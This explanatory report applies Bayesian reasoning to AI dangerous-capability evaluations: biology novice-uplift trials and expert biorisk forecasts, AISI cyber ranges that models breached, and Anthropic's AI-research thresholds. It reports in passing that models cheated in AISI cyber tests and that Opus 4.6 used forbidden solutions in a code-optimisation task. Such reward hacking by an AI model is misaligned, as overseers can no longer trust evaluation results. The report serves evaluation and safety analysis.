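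The trial gives better evidence about absolute changes than about ratios. Models changed the completion rate by −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. Doubling a rate of 6.6 percent would add 6.6 points, which is just inside the interval, while a 10-point rise is outside it. The absolute change matters because some estimates of harm depend on how many people gain a skill. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a 10-point rise in the share of science undergraduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. It estimates that, if a study of operational risk also gave significant results, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The trial's interval can't be applied directly to influenza, because participants worked on simplified, separate tasks in a laboratory that someone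 else had equipped. Anyone setting a threshold of "meaningful help" should still specify whether it is measured as a ratio or as a number of people.

### The estimate added afterwards

Because so few people finished, the team added a Bayesian analysis that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in individual skill. They estimated that models would raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval predicts the effect on a single new task. The interval for the primary endpoint coincidentally also ends at 2.62, but it concerns completing three tasks.

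How much of this estimate lies above a danger threshold can be approximated by treating the logarithm of the uplift as normally distributed. The interval then has its centre at 1.39, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is

(ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) / 3.92 = 0.32

An uplift of 2 is about 1.1 standard deviations above the centre, so the probability that the true uplift is above 2 is about 13 percent. The approximation also gives an 85 percent probability that models help at all, close to the 85.5 percent that Hong and colleagues calculated from the full analysis.

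The cut-off of 2 is only an example, and the answer depends heavily on it. About 41 percent of the probability lies above 1.5, but only 1 percent lies above 3. Anthropic's cut-off of 2.8 can't be used here because it applied to average scores on written plans, not to the share of people who succeed at a task.

The pooled estimate is a better guide than the primary endpoint to the likely size of the effect, because it uses far more data. But it is also easier to get wrong, because the team had not registered this analysis in advance and chose it from four candidates by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. The other three gave broadly similar pooled estimates, which reduces the worry that the choice of analysis affected the result but doesn't remove it. By contrast, the team changed its significance test and relaxed the success criterion for virus production before the analysts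 knew which participants had used models, so neither change could have been made to favour one group.

The analysis that gave 1.42 gives an uplift of 1.32 for the whole sequence of three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 would suggest an uplift of 2.9 for the sequence, but that would assume that the tasks are independent and that models help equally with each.

### How far the result reaches beyond mid-2025

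Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, noted in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He also warned that trials may understate what a model can do in the real world. A trial measures the model and its users together, and many users may be slow to learn how to get good answers. Outside developers might also need months to build tools that make a model more useful. Participants had four hours of training, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded an image, although images can help diagnose a failed experiment. It isn't clear that more use would have helped, since neither heavier use nor more uploads predicted success in cell culture.

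Novices gain more when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models outperformed an internet-only group and, on some tasks, experts. Even there, the novices seem to have left much of the models' ability unused. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices using models scored 28 percent on a virology test, while the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent, though the novices may have used different models.

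The trial's null result could mean that laboratory skill can't be learned from text, in which case better models would change little, or that the models of 2025 gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) investigates this using the participants' notebooks and conversations. In the cloning task, participants had to select the right pieces of DNA, a purely computational problem. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, the original analysis recorded 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

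The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29 (41 percent) instead of 12 in 56 (21 percent). If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 people in the model group would have completed the task, a success rate of 32 percent, and the risk ratio would have risen from 0.85 to about 1.8. This estimate is generous, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

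Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. This is evidence about the models' advice, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of what novices achieve with it. The reanalysis, published in November 2026, still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. The 2025 result therefore gives a developer little direct support for claiming that a 2026 model is below a threshold. The trial's most durable finding is that about one novice in fifteen completed the core tasks with the internet alone, a baseline that does not go out of date with each new model.

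### An expert forecast with a condition attached

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if models reached various levels of performance by early 2026.

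The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect that to happen until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, which developed the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025.

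If an expert's two estimates are 0.3 and 1.5 percent, and the expert learns only that the condition is true, the new estimate should be 1.5 percent. The estimates also put a limit on how likely the expert could have thought the condition was. Let q be its probability, and r the risk if it does not come true. The baseline is then the weighted average

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r can't be negative, q can't exceed 20 percent. If q is 10 percent, r is 0.17 percent, so the estimate would have fallen by nearly half if the models had failed the test. The medians came from a group and may not combine the way one person's estimates would, but the check works on any individual's answers.

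### Why the order matters

Writing down the update before the test makes it harder to reinterpret the test after seeing the result. A developer who hasn't done this can treat a low score as proof of safety and later dismiss a high one as mere book knowledge. The equation above rules that out, because if a high score would leave the estimate unchanged, a low score must too.

The institute repeated the exercise with Active Site's trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results were known, the median respondent predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. Virologists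 were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 percent, although differences between such small groups are uncertain.

Because people made those forecasts before the null result was known, it was possible to see who was surprised by it and whether they changed their minds. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A modest change is reasonable, since the trial covered only one route to an outbreak and the models available in one summer.

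### Objections to the 1.5 percent

The most obvious weakness of these forecasts is that nobody can check them. A year without an epidemic is almost as likely at an annual risk of 1.5 percent as at 0.3 percent. By the formula Kaur used for red-team prompts, it would take about 190 such years to shift the odds tenfold toward the lower figure. The experts also disagreed widely on similar questions. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range that the median doesn't show.

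On questions with known answers, forecasters made errors in both directions. The first panel expected models to match the virologists years later than they did, and the second greatly overestimated how much models would help novices. Both errors fit the objection that the test doesn't capture practical skill. An answer that an expert would recognise as useful may not help a novice who can't tell whether it is right or carry out the step it describes. The set of questions used can also vary. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives results only for the text part of the test. It excludes 172 questions that require images, although judging the health of cells by eye is part of the laboratory work.

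The experts may also have imagined a different situation when they answered. Someone who expects models to match top virologists in the 2030s may assume other advances by then, such as systems that can guide a beginner's hands. Models met the condition early, without those advances. If the forecast depended mainly on them, as it may have, 1.5 percent is too high for a model like o3. The trial supports this reading, because its participants could use o3, among other models, and it found no clear effect.

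The second panel provides a rough check on whether people adopted the higher figure. It gave its first forecasts after August 2025, when o3's result was already several months old. Its median was 0.3 percent, the same as the first panel's baseline. The panels had different members and defined an outbreak slightly differently. Some respondents may not have known about the result, and others may have counted on developers' recent safeguards. Still, if experts had generally updated as stated, the second panel's median should have been much higher.

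### How each study should move a claim

The trial is direct evidence that Claude Opus 4 does not give novices a dangerous amount of practical help, and someone who had relied on the model's written-planning scores should now be more confident of this. If danger means at least doubling success on a typical task, the approximation above leaves a 13 percent probability of danger. If a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the safeguards should still stay, because that probability is above the 9 percent cut-off from the previous section.

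The virology result weakens the claim that a model is below the danger threshold, but by less than the rise in forecast epidemic risk from 0.3 to 1.5 percent suggests. After o3's success, the test can no longer rule out dangerous capability in models at least as capable as o3. An evaluator who has already counted high virology scores against a model should not count them again because a panel attached a forecast to them. The fivefold increase in risk is also not a likelihood ratio of 5 for having reached a threshold, because the risk depends on attackers and defences as well as on the model.

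The forecasts are more useful for deciding what to do. A rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, since each epidemic kills more than 100,000 people. The experts also estimated the risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. They put it at 1.25 percent without new protections, and at 0.4 percent if AI companies prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Someone who thinks these figures are several times too high could still find the protections worthwhile.

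If the trial were repeated with newer models, its result could be used with both approaches, because Parry and colleagues' respondents have already said how they would react. If 25 percent of the model group and 5 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks, the respondents' median outbreak forecast would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. With groups the same size as in the actual trial, about 19 people would finish with models and four without. By the same method as before, the likelihood ratio for a doubling against no effect would be about 47, compared with 0.42 for the actual trial. An evaluator could then be nearly certain that models help novices substantially, while the estimated risk of an outbreak would have only about doubled.

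## Simulated network attacks: how a "no model has done this" claim fell in 2026

The biological studies relied on written tests and harmless stand-ins, so they never tested the danger directly. Cyber tests can come closer, because a model can attack a whole simulated company network without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds such networks, which it calls cyber ranges. Before April 2026, no model it had tested had finished the attack on a range called The Last Ones. By December, two models had repeatedly broken into a much better defended range called Zero Energy.

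| Published | Range | Model | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

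### Half an attack and a whole one

The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Claude Opus 4.6, which performed best before Mythos Preview, completed 16 steps on average.

That average is compatible with very different abilities. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step, and an attempt ends at the first failure. To average 16 steps, it needs about a 95 percent chance at each, and it would then finish all 32 in 22 percent of attempts. There would still be a 9 percent chance that it finished none of ten attempts. But a model that always completes the first 16 steps and can never do the seventeenth has the same average. An evaluator therefore can't tell from partial progress whether a model failed by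 chance or lacks a skill it needs to finish.

A finished attempt shows that the model can do every step. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or 220 in total. Its three finished attempts account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Someone who looked only at the averages would have seen a steady rise from 16 to 22 and missed the more important change, that some attempts now reached the end.

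### One success against a universal claim

"No model has finished The Last Ones" is a claim about every model, so one genuine success refutes it, even though all eight earlier models in AISI's comparison had failed. The evaluator only has to check that the success was real. If a scoring program wrongly recorded a finish in 1 percent of attempts, independently each time, three or more false finishes in ten attempts would happen about once in 9,000 tests. Repeated attempts therefore protect against random scoring errors, but not against a fault that affects every attempt, such as an unintended shortcut. Evaluators have good reason to look for shortcuts, because AISI reported in July that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

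The same results are much weaker evidence of how far the individual models differ. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 65 percent for Mythos Preview's true success rate. If Opus 4.6 had the same true rate, there would still be about a one in ten chance that all three successes came from Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's successes show that the range was solvable within Opus 4.6's budget, which makes Opus 4.6's failures more informative, but those failures are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 26 percent.

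In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much in about 18 percent of such comparisons. A second range, Cooling Tower, gave better evidence of improvement. It was built around industrial equipment, and the April version had failed on it. That version got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show a weakness with industrial equipment. The newer version cleared all of AISI's ranges, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anyone who had concluded from the April failure that the model could not attack industrial systems would have had to withdraw that claim within weeks.

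A claim about the next model needs different reasoning. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for predicting from a run of similar trials, puts the next trial's probability of success at (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). After eight models have failed, that is 1 in 10. But the rule assumes the models are interchangeable, and developers build each new model to be better than the last.

A trend is a better guide, although AISI's trend estimates underestimated progress. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster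 trend, and AISI could not say whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

GPT-5.5 was also the second model to finish The Last Ones. AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. From then on, a developer with a new leading model should have expected it to finish the range, and needed evidence to claim that it would not.

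None of this refuted the claim that every model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns hardened targets. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

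### How a larger budget reopens an old failure

AISI limited each attempt on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Models were still making progress when they reached the limit, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to get further with more tokens. It had tested two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with at most 10 million tokens per attempt. Four others had only five attempts each at the full 100 million, and five failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 45 percent. The claim that GPT-4o can't finish The Last Ones therefore only ever meant that it did not finish in ten attempts of up to 10 million tokens each.

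Real attackers choose their own token limits. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. That is about $2.30 per million tokens, so an attempt at The Last Ones would cost $230 at AISI's limit and $2,300 at ten times that limit, which a criminal group hoping for a large ransom could easily afford.

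AISI found that raising the token limit changes models' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast the frontier seems to move. If testers gave old models small budgets and new ones large budgets, part of the measured difference between them comes from the budget. Running the old models again with more tokens could then show that they were more capable than people thought and that progress since then was slower.

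### Zero Energy and a forecast that failed

AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI had planted a route for the model to find on earlier ranges, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that AISI planted none in Zero Energy. AISI gave the models only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network. It disabled their cyber safeguards and ran the tests without an internet connection.

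AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that the range took five months to build, and that AISI now worries models may become able to solve new ranges before it finishes building them. Such delays also weaken any claim that no model has passed a new test, because a model that could solve Zero Energy may have existed for some time before AISI was ready to run it.

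The forecast, like the two trend estimates, was too slow. If each were equally likely to be too slow or too fast, and the errors were independent, all three would be too slow one time in eight. The errors probably weren't independent, since all three concern the same burst of progress. Even so, a forecaster with this record should give more probability to fast outcomes next time, rather than just moving the same forecast a few months earlier.

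Twelve successes in twelve runs support a true success rate of at least 78 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The bound for GPT-6 Astra is 76 percent, which excludes a twelfth run that an infrastructure problem cut short. Counting that run as a failure would lower the bound only to 66 percent.

These bounds apply only to Zero Energy. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. It was small and had no real users, no old systems, and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection because it worked poorly inside the simulation. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some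 share of British company networks unaided.

### The router error and the missing control

A misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. This was a better start than AISI had intended, although the models still had no login details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI described this as starting from "assumed compromise".

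Because of the error, the test gives no evidence of how often the model can get in from outside. The chance of a complete attack is the chance of gaining entry multiplied by the chance of finishing from there. Zero Energy puts GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of finishing after entry at 78 percent or more on this network. The model would therefore complete the whole attack at least about 8 percent of the time if it gained entry 10 percent of the time, and at least about 70 percent of the time if it gained entry 90 percent of the time. The test can't distinguish between these cases.

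The evidence about what the models did once inside still holds. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The comparison with The Last Ones also holds up better than one might expect, because attackers on that range also start with network access.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, "the control model". Sol's failures are useful evidence against the worry that the error made the range easy for any capable model. If such models could finish 80 percent of the time with the better start, the chance of Sol failing even three times in a row would be below 1 percent.

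Sol's failures don't show whether the Astra models would have succeeded without the error. Sol could fail just as consistently whether or not the Astra models needed the better start, so its failures have a likelihood ratio close to 1 on that question. Running an Astra model on the corrected network would test this. AISI plans to test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside. Running every model from both would show how much the head start helped each one.

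Sol may not have had the same advantage. The error let a model reach the internal systems only if the model noticed the error and used it, so a weaker model could run on the same faulty network and gain nothing. AISI could check the records of Sol's attempts to see whether Sol used the error.

The Astra results are more useful as a positive control for Sol, because they show the range was solvable. Sol's failures are stronger evidence of a low success rate if it made more attempts. Twelve failures would allow a true success rate of up to 22 percent, and five would allow up to 45 percent. AISI also said that Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup.

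### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had already treated Sol as High in cybersecurity. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, OpenAI described Sol as better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably attacking hardened targets from start to finish without help. Sol's failures on Zero Energy fit that description well, so they modestly strengthen the older claim.

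In August, OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, and on 1 September it concluded that the model did. The August results could justify precautions, but only the September finding contradicts the claim that every model tested so far is below Critical.

Different tests bear on the two parts of OpenAI's definition of Critical. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports results on real software and hardware that are relevant to the part about exploiting unknown flaws of every severity.

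| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did much better than Sol, but it failed every Elite challenge, which counts against the most demanding reading of "every severity". The difficulty labels are also a poor guide to how far a model is from the threshold. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so Elite may not be just one step beyond Hard.

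Zero Energy is relevant to the other part, new kinds of attack from a high-level goal, because the models were given only a goal, with no planted route. But the router error meant they did not have to break in from outside, and a single network without defenders is weak evidence about hardened targets. AISI said its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. Those results are valuable as outside evidence, but they came three months after OpenAI's decision, which has to be based on what OpenAI knew in September.

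### Combining the evidence in a Bayesian network

Such different kinds of evidence are hard to combine by informal judgment, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a formal method in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley. They argue that companies' cyber thresholds often rely on capability tests alone and don't specify who would attack whom. Definitions also differ between companies. Amazon's threshold, for example, concerns help to a moderately skilled person. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so Sol's failure to finish Zero Energy alone would not show that it is below a threshold like Amazon's.

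The proposal is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is something uncertain and each arrow runs from a cause to what it affects. Every node has a table of probabilities for each combination of its causes. When evidence about one node arrives, Bayes' rule updates all the others. Jackson and colleagues apply the method to phishing, but a small network with invented numbers shows how it would handle Zero Energy. Let C mean that a model is at Critical, F that the range has a fault that helps the attacker, and R that the model wins every run. Arrows run from C and F to R, so

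P(C, F, R) = P(C) × P(F) × P(R | C, F)

| | Wins every run, sound range | Wins every run, faulty range |
|---|---|---|
| Model at Critical | 80% | 90% |
| Model below Critical | 10% | 40% |

Suppose an outsider initially puts the probability that the model is at Critical at 50 percent, and the probability of a fault at 10 percent. A model at Critical then wins every run with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a model below Critical does so with probability 0.13. Winning every run therefore has a likelihood ratio of 6.2 and raises the outsider's probability of Critical to 86 percent. When AISI discloses the fault, only the right-hand column applies, so the ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 and the probability to 69 percent. The same scores still favour Critical, but less strongly.

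Sol's failures help to set the 40 percent in the bottom row of the table. If the fault had made the range easy for every model, that figure should have been close to 90 percent, and the result would have provided almost no evidence. One model's failures can't determine the figure precisely, but they are a reason to keep it well below 90 percent.

A network can also prevent double counting. An evaluator can multiply two likelihood ratios of 4 to get 16 only if the tests' errors are independent once the model's true capability is known. They may not be independent if two groups used similar tools or made the same mistake in setting up the model. Adding a node for that common cause, with arrows to both results, reduces their combined weight.

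Jackson and colleagues want the network to cover harm as well as capability. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting round a model's safeguards, then a 30 percent chance of breaking into a computer network, a 40 percent chance of evading its defenders and an 80 percent chance of finishing the attack. Multiplied together, these give about a 1 percent chance of success. If a developer released an equally capable model with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, the attacker could remove the safeguards and the chance would rise to about 10 percent.

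That case may arise soon. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because AISI's results suggest that open models lag the leading models by four to six months. In July, however, AISI had cautioned that its past measurements of the gap did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps. A network can represent this disagreement by assigning probabilities to different release dates.

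Evaluators can also add real incidents to the network. Jackson and colleagues describe a November 2025 Anthropic investigation that found a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. At that time, no model had finished The Last Ones in AISI's tests. An evaluator who used only the range results would have missed what a model could already do with some human direction.

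The method's results are only as accurate as the diagram and the numbers in it. A node with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and experts will have to guess many of them. A missing node is a worse problem because nobody sees it. Someone who drew the network above before December might well have left out F, since AISI had not yet reported any fault. That person would have used the column for a sound range, arrived at 89 percent for Critical, and had no place in the diagram to enter the news about the router.

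## Automation of AI research: old tests passed and thresholds rewritten

AISI built a harder cyber range when models finished its existing ones. Anthropic had no harder tests of AI research ready in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks the company had used to show that its models were below the danger threshold. Instead, it based its claim that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold mainly on a survey of 16 employees. By July it had also revised the threshold three times.

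Anthropic has a threshold for automated AI research because models that do this work could speed up AI progress so much that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk no longer keep pace. It also treats models' ability to do AI research as an early warning of what they might do in other sciences.

### Tests that no longer separate models

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the relevant threshold was AI R&D-4. A model would reach it if it could do the whole job of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. Testing this directly would take months of varied work, so Anthropic used shorter tasks as rule-out tests.

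| Task | Cut-off | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times | 190 times, or 427 with an experimental scaffold |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Build a scaffold that improves a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Train a four-legged robot to move | 12 | 21.0 and 22.0 in two versions |
| Complete scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.612 |
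| Forecast a time series, hard version | error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 (missed) |
| Write a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 65.8% (missed) |

These passes deserve somewhat less weight. Anthropic ran each test 30 times and in most cases reported the best score. In two parts of a code-optimisation test, Opus 4.6 also used solutions that the task explicitly forbade.

Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the threshold, and it did not argue that the two misses supported the old claim. A single failure would rule out danger if every dangerous model would pass. But Anthropic equates the compiler cut-off with about 40 hours of human work, and an entry-level researcher might miss it too. In that case, a model could miss it and still be able to replace such a researcher.

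To calculate what an evaluator should believe after such a pass, suppose that the evaluator would put the probability of danger at 20 percent without any test, and that a dangerous model passes 99 percent of the time. Suppose also that 10 percent of older models below the threshold pass, as do 90 percent of newer, stronger models that are still below it.

- An older model fails. The likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 0.9, and the probability of danger drops to 0.3 percent.
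- A newer model passes. The ratio is 0.99 / 0.9, or 1.1, and the probability rises to 22 percent.

Passing the test is almost no evidence that the newer model is dangerous, because nearly every strong model passes. But the evaluator can't apply the 0.3 percent estimate to it, because that estimate depended on a model failing the test. The probability that the newer model is dangerous returns to roughly what it would have been without the test, and the developer needs other evidence to lower it again.

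### Sixteen employees

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their area, given three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools. The company included people in general research and maintenance roles because earlier surveys had focused on heavy users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate.

Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Some of the five who answered positively gave conflicting answers to other questions, for instance calling the model a possible replacement while doubting that it could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the result as 0 of 16.

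That count was wrong by one. In its original review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, so the correct result was fifteen people who thought replacement unlikely and one who gave no direct answer.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds a more serious fault in the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A respondent who saw a 45 percent chance would have ticked the same box as one who saw a 1 percent chance, so the survey could not support a claim that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1 percent, or letting people enter any percentage. It also thought the survey's title and wording might have nudged people towards low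 answers. For example, the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

Besides the survey, Anthropic had staff reports that the model lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans and lost track of context in large codebases. The company also found many real research tasks that the model had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Even so, Anthropic described its position as a "gray zone" and expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. As a precaution, it prepared the sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required.

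The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the release was correct but objected to basing it on a staff survey, and warned that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not get the right answer for a stronger model. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report's evidence. Its own test results persuaded it, along with months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field. Most of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic made the claim in February.

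### Checking only the alarming answers

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, this kind of follow-up can mislead because it can only lower the number of positive answers. People who misread the question and answered "unlikely" are not asked again.

Suppose each employee has a one-in-four chance of first giving the opposite of the answer they would give after careful thought. If two of the 16 would say yes after careful thought, about five would say yes at first, most of them mistakenly. Checking those five would leave about 1.5, which is closer to the correct count of two. If eight would say yes after careful thought, about eight would also say yes at first, because the mistakes cancel out. Checking only the positive answers would then lower a correct count to about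 six. Anthropic could have told these cases apart by also questioning some of the eleven who said no. If each of the eleven had a one-in-ten chance of changing their mind when questioned, questioning them all would have had a 69 percent chance of changing at least one answer.

How much this matters depends on how staff would have answered the survey about a dangerous model. Anthropic set no cut-off in advance but said it would expect "many affirmative responses" across most or all areas of its work for such a model. For example, 15 percent of staff might say yes about a model below the threshold.

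| Staff who say yes to a model at the threshold | Five of 16 say yes | None of 16 say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 43 to 1 for "below" | over 10 million to 1 for "below" |
| 50% | roughly neutral | nearly 5,000 to 1 for "below" |

If "many" means 70 percent, the first answers already supported Anthropic's claim and the follow-up was hardly needed. If it means 50 percent, the first answers were neutral and all the support came from five private conversations. The very large numbers also depend on the 16 people having judged independently, which is unlikely for colleagues who use the same tools and discuss the same model. The columns differ only because of the follow-up, so the useful comparison is between them.

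### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

A model that cannot fully replace human researchers could still be dangerous. METR pointed out that if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, AI progress could accelerate massively. Anthropic's older policy had a separate, higher threshold for "dramatic acceleration", called AI R&D-5. On 24 February 2026, the same month it released Opus 4.6, the company replaced this threshold and the lower one with a single threshold. The new threshold covers models that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. According to Business Today (2026), one benchmark in the new policy is compressing years of scientific progress into a fraction of the time.

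Anthropic revised the definition in April and again on 8 July. Under the July wording, a developer can reach the threshold in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, and it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

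To count as twice the normal rate, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

"Twice the rate" means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a doubled rate would deliver in one year. If computing power still only triples in that year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Doubling the overall rate therefore requires tripling the rate of algorithmic progress, the part that research can most directly speed up.

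Doubling researchers' productivity falls well short of this, according to the policy. The median employee in the Opus 4.6 survey estimated a productivity gain of 100 percent, or a doubling. If algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research output, doubling output speeds up algorithmic progress by 41 percent and overall progress by 21 percent. The square root reflects the assumption that ideas get harder to find and experiments still need computing time.

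In July, Anthropic applied both parts of the definition to Claude Opus 5. It reported that the model's AI research capabilities were comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5, that the model was "not close to" replacing the company's researchers, and that it did not cross the threshold for acceleration. The finding on replacement gives some indication of the margin, but the finding on acceleration does not, because it would be true of a model far below a doubling or just below one.

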